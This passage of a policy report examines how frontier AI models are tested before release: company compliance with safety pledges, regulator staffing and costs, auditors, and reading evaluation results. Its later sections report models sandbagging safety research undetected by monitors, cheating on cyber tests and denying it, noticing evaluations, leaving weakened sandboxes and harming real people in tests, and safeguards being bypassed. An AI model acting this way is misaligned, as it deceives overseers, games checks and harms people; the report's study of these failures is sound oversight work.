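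Someone checking whether a company kept its promise to test would want to know how long outside testers had to test the model, and their names, because they can confirm that they took part. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collected these details for the main models of nine companies, from public documents and a survey, up to 3 June 2026.

| Company and model | Outside testers named | Longest continuous access before release |
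|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI and others | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not disclosed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others | Not disclosed |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None; the company says it commissioned no such tests | None |
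| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | None named | Not disclosed |

Even the longest access period in the table is shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example for testing most risks.

The evaluators named in the table are not necessarily independent. OpenAI and Google both offer to pay outside testers, though they say that payment never depends on the results. Both also have the final say over what their model documents include about the testers' findings. An evaluator needs OpenAI's approval before publishing details of its work on one of the company's unreleased models.

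### Scores against the promises of 2023

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each using words from the original text, and scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The three questions on red-teaming were whether the company tests internally, whether it uses outside testers, and whether the tests cover all the risks it promised to cover. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

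The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every risk covered by the commitment. They were also the only two to get credit for sharing information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because there were three questions and none of the five companies that scored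 above zero met all three, so the sixteen together can have earned at most 10 of 48 points, or 21%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, and companies never promised to publish such evidence except under the commitment on public reporting. The scores therefore don't show that companies broke about half their promises. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories, such as those on guarding model weights for a company that mostly doesn't build models. Other scores overstate compliance. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically.

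The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies do. Companies that signed first scored higher, but they may have signed first because they were already doing much of the work. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment. Researchers could then at least compare those reports with earlier practice.

### Missing frameworks and weaker pledges

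The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required a document by a known date. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, while twenty had signed the commitments. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's tracker listed the Chinese developer 01.AI among the companies without a framework and xAI's framework as a draft.

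By mid-2026, Z.ai and Mistral still had not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul, about sixteen months after they were due, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral complained to Axios that the institute's scoring penalises open models, whose users can build in the controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That may be a fair objection to a low grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it promised.

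The companies that published frameworks have since made them less strict. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. OpenAI's framework now allows the company to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do.

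There is a serious argument for an exception for competition. If the most careful company stops while the others continue, companies that test less will lead the field. But Freshfields' account of the Seoul pledge mentions no such exception, and every signatory knew in 2024 that it had competitors. A promise to hold back a dangerous model matters most when holding it back is expensive. These four companies changed the terms as their models became more capable, and anyone who checks each company only against its current framework would miss those changes.

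### The 2026 scorecard

For its index, the institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 measures. No company earned more than a C+ overall. In the risk assessment category, which covers testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and the other four failed.

The reviewers' most useful finding was that no company had published an independent review of its own safety tests, in which outsiders check that the company ran the tests properly and drew the right conclusions. Outside testing of a model doesn't replace such a review, since an outside tester might spend two weeks on the model's hacking skills and never look at the company's biology results.

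The grades are less reliable than the facts behind them, such as which company named which tester. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios notes that several reviewers share its concerns. Each reviewer could also decide how much weight to give each measure.

### Models released without a safety report

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety tests. The company said the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", so it fell within the 2023 commitments. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that the omission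 appeared to break Google's promises to the White House and at the summit.

Google then published a short model card, followed by a longer report in late June. On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its pledges, in an open letter that PauseAI organised and shared with TIME. They called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and asked Google to define clearly when it considers a model deployed. Google told TIME that it had given the model to UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. It also named three outside evaluators that had received the model.

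The word "experimental" is a poor excuse for a free product open to the whole public, because people seeking help with a weapon can use it whatever the release is called. The excuse might be reasonable for a test with a few hundred volunteers. Google faced no penalty. Its later documentation has been fuller, and for Gemini 3 Pro it published a separate report on tests under its safety framework, though nobody outside the company can say how much the criticism contributed to these changes.

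OpenAI's decision the same spring to publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 was easier to defend. It said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (Fortune, 2025), and its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. The 2023 promises covered only models that went beyond the existing best, so OpenAI probably broke none of them. By the same reasoning, a company would not have to report on any model except its strongest, even if far more people used a weaker one.

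Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, and safety researchers criticised it too. Meta has since improved. Its safety report on Muse Spark, a 2026 model, runs to at least 70 pages, and the company rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's index. A delay like Google's could now break California's law if the model is above the compute threshold.

### Companies that did more than they had promised

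In April 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview could identify thousands of previously unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers. The company limited the model to an early-access programme called Project Glasswing, which has since grown, according to Tom's Hardware. The 2023 commitments covered only testing and reporting, so Anthropic could have sold the model to everybody without breaking them.

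OpenAI has given UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished details of how it monitors its models, including the monitoring models' written reasoning. None of the three sets of promises requires such deep access. Outside testers finished testing Meta's Muse Spark before Meta's staff began using it widely, whereas OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended after the model had been used broadly inside the company. The 2023 commitments do not cover testing before internal use.

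Some companies have also run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps real people with a dangerous task. In one, novices attempted laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated the trial and helped pay for it. The research was expensive, and no pledge specifically required it. One of the models used was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released without a safety report.

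Companies can stop such extra work without breaking a promise. Anthropic, for example, ran uplift trials on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on its successor, Opus 4.7. None of the nine companies in the index reported an uplift trial for the model it was graded on.

### What the checks miss

Both the 2025 study and the 2026 index mainly score what companies disclose. Suppose two developers each say an outside firm tested their model's hacking ability before launch. One gave its testers three weeks and a version without safeguards, while the other gave two days and a version that refused most requests. If neither mentions these details, both get the same mark. The institute admits it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true.

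Scoring companies on what they disclose can also penalise honesty. OpenAI admitted that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after its staff were already using it widely, and reviewers criticised the company for that timing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoided that criticism because they did not say when their outside tests took place relative to internal use.

The checks are weakest for models that a company hasn't released, because there may be no model card to read. A researcher who had read every public document would have had no warning of OpenAI's break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian government website.

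The best reason to take the September accord seriously is that external auditors could look inside the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each signatory has agreed to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

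Outsiders will be able to see in January whether each company has named an auditor. They may learn little else, because under the accord the auditor's reports go to the company's board and no public version is required. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

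## Staffing, paying for and scheduling tests by a regulator

A regulator that tests models itself doesn't have to rely on a company's own results, but it needs qualified staff. Britain, the United States and the European Union each employ fairly few testers. Britain has the most, though they have no legal powers, and the EU finds it hard to hire testers despite having the strongest powers.

### Staff, money and output

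| Body | Staff | Money | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 30 models tested by the end of 2025 |
| CAISI | No figure in NIST's budget presentation | $11 million in 2026, with $28 million requested for 2027 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, including over 40 in its safety unit | About €46.5 million in 2025, plus €9.08 million for outside help | Information requests to developers since August 2026 |

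The British figures come from UK AISI and from the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). The institute also employs policy and operations staff, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put its total staff at about 250 in August 2025. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million, which would raise the yearly budget to about £106 million if ministers spread it over three years. The technology industry had asked for the increase, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, the industry's trade association.

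CAISI has about an eighth of UK AISI's yearly budget. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI work in fiscal 2026, of which CAISI got $10 million, according to a letter from House members that ARI (2026) published. NIST (2026) puts CAISI's share at $11 million and requests $28 million for 2027, partly to analyse Chinese models. The same budget request would cut NIST's total funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). According to Bullock, the draft Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST and authorised $100 million a year for it, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

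Staff counts for the European Commission's AI Office depend on which officials they include. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the Office's safety unit had over 40 people, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36. The Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

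The Commission also pays for outside expertise. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots, five of them for particular risks. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on LessWrong, lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million for loss of control. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the CBRN lot and will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

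### What one evaluation costs

Evaluators publish much more about their results than about their costs, but dividing budgets by output gives a very rough estimate of the cost per evaluation. CAISI completed its 40 evaluations in the 21 months after the first testing agreements, which works out to a little under $500,000 each on a budget of $11 million a year. UK AISI has averaged about 14 models a year, or nearly £5 million per model at its current budget. Both figures are probably too high because the budgets also pay for other work. UK AISI's large research programme and grants would explain most of the gap between the two figures.

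Testing time varies just as much. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most risks, while the longest access that companies disclosed in 2026 was two to three weeks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and that the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the model's announcement. Showing that a safeguard works takes longer than showing that it fails, because one successful attempt is enough to prove it can be broken, while testers who fail to break it in six hours have learned very little.

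Computing can cost more than staff. UK AISI warns that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a long simulated attack, and each attempt uses $200 of computing. A tester who tries once will almost certainly see it fail. For a 90% chance of seeing at least one success, she needs about 230 attempts, which cost $46,000. Testing fifty such tasks this way would cost $2.3 million, but a criminal gang that cares about only one target might be willing to pay the $46,000.

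UK AISI has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, but it can't run a closed model there unless the developer hands over the weights. Otherwise the model runs on the developer's servers. Someone has to pay for that computing, and a tester who gets it free from the company can make only as many attempts as the company allows.

### How many testers a regulator needs

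Suppose a law covers 25 releases a year, and each needs tests in four risk areas, with five testers working for a month on each area. The work comes to 25 × 4 × 5 × 1 = 500 person-months a year, or about 42 full-time testers before allowing for leave. At $250,000 a year per tester, including overheads, they would cost $10.5 million, which is nearly all of CAISI's current budget.

The four risk areas and the month match the EU's Code of Practice. Five testers per area is a guess. Readers can replace the number of releases with real figures, such as UK AISI's 14 models a year or CAISI's 23 evaluations a year.

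| Assumptions | Person-months | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 releases, one month per test | 500 | 42 |
| 14 releases, UK AISI's average | 280 | 23 |
| 23 releases, CAISI's average | 460 | 38 |
| 200 releases | 4,000 | 333 |
| 25 releases and three updates to each, all fully tested | 2,000 | 167 |
| 25 releases, two weeks per test | 250 | 21 |

The number of testers a regulator needs is proportional to each input, so it depends most on the number of covered models, which can vary most. Test length probably varies by a factor of two or three, and testing updates could multiply the work by four, but the number of covered models could vary far more. The drafters of the EU's Code warned that its compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and China's regulator completed 133 full filings in two months, or about 800 a year. Testing that many at 20 person-months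 each would take more than 1,300 people. China can handle this volume because its tests are mostly questions and answers. A legislature that sets a low threshold therefore, perhaps without realizing it, commits its regulator to either hiring hundreds of people or testing superficially.

A regulator staffed for the average workload would also be short of testers in busy periods. If 25 releases fall at random through the year and each takes a month to test, three or more models will be under test on about 35% of days. A team of 42 can fully staff only two at a time. Having enough people on 98% of days means covering five models at once, which takes 100 testers. They would cost $25 million a year, nearly as much as CAISI's entire 2027 request. Real peaks may be worse, because rivals often launch at about the same time.

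Shortening the review without cutting the work raises the peak number of testers needed. If the same 20 person-months must fit into two weeks, each model needs 40 testers instead of 20, and the regulator needs a total of about 120 for the same 98% coverage. A one-week review raises the total to about 160, so a shorter review saves money only if the testers do less work.

Testing in stages would take less staff time than fully testing every version. Two testers per risk area could screen a version in a week, which takes two person-months instead of the 20 needed for a full test. A regulator could then screen 100 versions a year and fully test the 15 that look most worrying with the same 500 person-months. Screening would miss some dangerous models, especially those whose abilities only appear after a lot of work on prompts and tools. Without it, though, a team of 42 could fully test only 25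 of the 100 versions.

### Hiring people and handling unreleased models

Most UK AISI staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to work there, according to The New York Times. The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, with low taxes. It hires only EU citizens and tries to keep a balance of nationalities. Transformer reported that some candidates took other jobs while waiting months for an answer. At least two of the Office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the European Commission reported the appointment about 20 months later in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

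Paying 42 testers $1 million each would cost $42 million a year, less than half a percent of the $10 billion revenue of Model A's hypothetical developer. A modest fee on large developers could cover it. The harder problem is that civil service pay scales don't allow such salaries, and ministers would have to defend paying testers several times a minister's salary.

Security clearance shrinks the hiring pool further. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, which is one reason it grew faster than the AI Office. American clearances are generally open only to citizens and can take months. The most useful government tests are often the classified ones, because companies can't run them. A regulator may therefore have to exclude good foreign researchers from the work it most needs done.

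The developer has to supply a version of the model with reduced safeguards as well as the one customers will get. The version with reduced safeguards is more dangerous, as UK AISI found when models it was testing in July 2026 acted against real people and organisations. A regulator therefore needs sealed computers and staff to watch them. It also needs rules on share dealing, because a tester may know how good Google's next model is, and investors would pay for that information.

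Release cycles are now sometimes shorter than a proper test. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and 25 days later it was already delaying the next version, Astra 6.1. A test of 20 business days takes 28 calendar days, so one that began on Astra's launch day would not have finished by then.

Testers can start early by testing earlier versions of a model during training, as UK AISI did with a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, but they would still have to check that the final model behaves like the earlier one. They can also reuse testing software, such as UK AISI's free platform, Inspect, which DSIT describes as an international reference point.

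### Political pressure on testers

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the post for four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Tom's Hardware. Burns had already moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job.

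Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) refers to reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. The department had confirmed only that he resigned. NIST's director became acting head, CAISI's fourth leader of the year.

Members of both parties also worried that officials were silencing the agency. In June, Budd (2026), a letter from a Republican senator, cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. In August, Khanna asked why CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to study. Any ban must have had exceptions, because CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July.

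Nearly everyone who knows how to test frontier models has worked for a developer or been paid by one, so a government that disqualifies people for past employment will have trouble finding competent testers. An administration can still reasonably worry about a former Anthropic employee testing Anthropic's rivals. Britain dealt with a similar conflict by removing the financial interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026, so selling was an expensive way to show independence, and few governments could ask it of everyone they hire.

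The British institute has other reasons to be careful about criticising AI companies. It belongs to a department that wants those companies to invest in Britain, and the budget package that gave the institute £120 million also included up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a biosecurity laboratory. The institute's testers don't get the credits, and it published awkward results about OpenAI only weeks before the announcement. Still, a minister who is negotiating a gift from a company may not want a critical report about it to come out during the talks.

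A fixed term for the director and a budget set for several years would help protect the regulator from interference. A legal deadline for publishing a summary of each test might help more, because if someone ordered a result suppressed, outsiders would see that the summary was missing. Officials could still withhold dangerous details.

### Licensed auditors

Private auditors can pay market salaries, hire foreigners and sell one audit to satisfy several governments. If the number of covered models doubles, auditors can grow faster than a government agency. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen this sector because many governments will want to be confident that models have been properly tested.

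Someone has to decide who qualifies as an auditor. Illinois law requires "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted auditing standards, but Bullock doubts that requirements this vague can work, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write better ones. The Great American AI Act draft would have had CAISI license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest, minimum audit standards and disclosure of who funds the auditors. This work would also require skilled staff, though fewer than testing every model.

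If developers choose and pay their own auditors, Bullock expects a race to the bottom, with auditors competing to cause their customers the least trouble. Auditors have a reputation to protect, and the FRONTIER Act would revoke the licence of one that approved bad safeguards, but that threat works only after something has gone wrong, which may be too late for catastrophic risks. It would be better for a regulator to charge developers a fee and assign the auditor itself, so that auditors don't lose customers by being strict.

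Even then, the same few organisations would do much of the work. SecureBio (2026) is part of the consortium that won the EU's CBRN contract and had an earlier contract from CAISI. OpenAI and Meta have both named it as an outside tester of their models. This overlap may be unavoidable while so few people can test for biological risks, and it doesn't mean that SecureBio's work is bad. But a government that hires SecureBio to check OpenAI or Meta is hiring one of that company's own suppliers. Demand for outside testers is also about to rise, because the companies that signed the White House accord have made a non-binding commitment to hire auditors by the end of December 2026.

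Trump administration officials worried instead about evaluators' ties to effective altruism, although some of the firms have met with CAISI, according to Eastland. A licensing system could address both kinds of bias by requiring auditors to disclose their funders and publish their methods, so that others could repeat the tests.

Testing rules should also say what a company must do about an auditor's findings. Bullock points out that the draft act let CAISI penalise a company that failed to hire an auditor or withheld records from one, but did not clearly require the company to fix the problems the auditor found.

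### Testers inside companies

The SAFE AI draft in Congress and an Australian parliamentary committee propose that officials work inside companies, where they can see a model while it is still in training. They could also catch problems in models that are never released, such as the OpenAI agent behind the Medicare breach.

Placing officials inside companies also makes staffing more predictable. A regulator that placed ten inspectors in each of nine companies would need 90 people, whether those companies released 25 models a year or 250. The inspectors could follow a model through development instead of starting from nothing a month before launch.

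The usual objection to resident inspectors is that they come to see things the company's way. They eat lunch with the staff, depend on them for explanations and may hope for a job there at several times the pay. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one power plant. AI regulators could do the same, and also ban inspectors from joining the company for a year or two after they leave the regulator, though the ban would put off some of the best candidates.

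Companies would also object to outsiders seeing their training methods, which are far more valuable than the contents of a model card. And a government can place people only where it has authority or an invitation. A new law could put American officials in OpenAI's offices but not in Moonshot's in Beijing, so the officials would still need to test foreign models from outside.

### Checking the developer's own tests

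The cheapest arrangement is for companies to run the tests and officials to check them, because the developer already has the model, the computing power and the staff. Under the EU's Code, the developer must also send the AI Office its methods and samples of the model's answers so that the Office can check the tests.

If three officials spend two weeks on each of 25 releases a year, the work takes about 38 person-months, or a little over three full-time staff. If each model also had three updates that needed the same testing, the work would take about 13 staff, and the AI Office could do that much now.

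Officials won't catch a test that the developer ran badly but described well if they only read its reports, so they should repeat some of the tests. Suppose a developer runs 50 tests and five are seriously flawed. If officials repeat five at random, they have a 42% chance of catching at least one flawed test. If they repeat ten, the chance is 69%. The developer doesn't know which tests officials will pick, so it has a reason to run all of them properly.

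Inspecting a company's own tests works less well for risks the company never tested. A company that never thought to check whether its model attacks the software around it would pass every inspection of the tests it did run. Officials therefore need some tests of their own that developers haven't seen, particularly for hacking and weapons, where officials may know things the company doesn't. They also need enough practice at testing to recognise a badly designed test from a written description, a skill people tend to lose if they only review paperwork.

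## Judging what a test before release has shown

Interpreting test results has become harder in 2026, even for a well-staffed regulator, because the strongest models often detect that they are being tested and developers replace them every few months.

### Five questions about one result

Suppose a government institute has tested Model A, the invented model that is good at hacking. It reports that the model solved 12 of 50 hacking tasks, below the alarm threshold of 20. A reader can ask five questions to judge how reassuring this result is.

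1. What did the tasks measure? If all 50 involved breaking into websites, the result reveals little about attacks on phone networks and nothing about biological weapons.
2. Which version did the institute test? An early snapshot, the final model without safeguards and the product that customers get can all score differently.
3. What access did the testers have? With only a chat window, they couldn't give the model hacking software or look at its internal activity.
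4. How hard did they try? One attempt per task is a poor imitation of a criminal gang that has six months.
5. Who chose the threshold, and when? A limit of 20 means more if the institute set it before seeing the 12.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much the second and fifth answers can matter. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A hacking score for Mythos therefore indicates what someone could do with Fable after getting past its safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them. METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so its result for that ability probably errs on the safe side, though an early version could be weaker at something else.

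The threshold was more contentious. Anthropic's safety framework sets it at models that double the pace of the company's own AI research, and Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that METR had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. That figure was for a newer internal model of fairly similar ability. The central estimate ranged from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeat calculations gave two or more. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

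An estimate whose range includes the limit can't show whether a model is above or below it. A rule has to state in advance how to treat such a result, for instance by counting the limit as crossed if the upper end of the range is above it. thezvi complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result in biology or hacking would have triggered the next threshold.

Developers can also decide after seeing a result that the test was flawed. Anthropic classified a result as inconclusive when a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of its thresholds on harmful manipulation. The test seemed saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top to be told apart, and it used simulated targets instead of people. Those are good scientific reasons, but a company that can set aside an alarming score should have to run a better test before it treats the matter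 as open.

### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

If a model breaks into a bank's network during a test, the testers know it has that ability and can use the record to prove it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too few attempts.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that Model A can carry out a particular serious attack, and that testers would wrongly report this ability 5% of the time if the model lacked it. The table uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence.

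| Chance that testers find the ability if it is there | Official's estimate if they find it | Official's estimate if they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 27% |
| 60% | 84% | 15% |
| 95% | 89% | 2% |

Even a weak test doubles the official's estimate if it finds the ability, but it barely changes the estimate if it finds nothing. Only a very thorough test that finds nothing should reassure the official much.

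A test can also miss a rare success by chance, since one may take hundreds of attempts to appear. If Model A fails at an attack 60 times in a row, its true success rate could still be nearly 5%, because a model with that rate would fail all 60 attempts about one time in 20.

Positive results need checking too, because models cheat. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. The models admitted it less than half the time when testers asked afterwards. Stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, which suggests that training matters more than ability. A tester who counts successes without reading the records will therefore overestimate what some models can do.

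### How much effort changes a score

Even a modest effort to bring out a model's full ability, known as elicitation, can raise its score considerably. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help, for example by making repeated attempts, refining the prompts or training the model further. With eight hours of computing on one high-end Nvidia chip, they raised the agent's score on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting score. A similar gain would take Model A from 12 tasks solved to about 17, close to the alarm threshold of 20.

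The wording of a task can also affect a test's results. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks, some framed as safety research and some as work on improving AI abilities. thezvi quotes the company's results in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden scoring list when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as improving AI abilities. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the company's monitors did not flag it.

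Marcus Williams of OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra treats these tasks as suspicious and underperforms instead of refusing openly. He says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The motive makes little difference to a tester, because a model might underperform at least as much on a task about attacking a hospital, which probably looks more suspicious than safety research. Testers can check for this by giving the model the same technical problem in harmless wording and comparing the scores.

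### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. When UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 高. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

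Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested can underestimate how often it notices. UK AISI found that Astra could solve, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down can presumably also notice a test without mentioning it.

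Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed records of automated tests, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's records reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is lower than UK AISI's 96% partly because it doesn't count passing thoughts about being tested.

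cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That is a serious gap. If a model notices a test in nearly every run and behaves well, readers can't tell whether it would do the same for a customer. Anthropic concedes part of the point. It rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, but acknowledged that the model's suspicions make its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

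The company's sandbox tests offer a rough check. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often each model used files or credentials from outside it.

| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside | Records in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have almost the same level of awareness but very different rates of misbehaviour, so awareness alone probably doesn't explain Mythos 5.2's low rate. However, the awareness and misbehaviour figures come from different tests, and three models is a very small sample.

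Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reason a lot about how others will judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models even where the absolute numbers were wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" so far on its Sonnet 5 model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among the limitations of its analysis that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

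A model can also be wrong about what is real. In UK AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, Mythos 5's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

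One recommendation is that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. This seems right because a model that mistakes real people for part of a test can make the same mistake after release.

### Results that go out of date

Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release in June 2026. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of hacking requests. The export controls that followed were a response to a narrower bypass. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) points out that perfect resistance is probably impossible for now. The testers' conclusion could therefore be correct even though a narrower bypass was later found and the model was taken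 off the market.

A common scale would help officials decide whether a newly found weakness invalidates an earlier result. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. Officials may not want companies to write the scale used to rate their own products.

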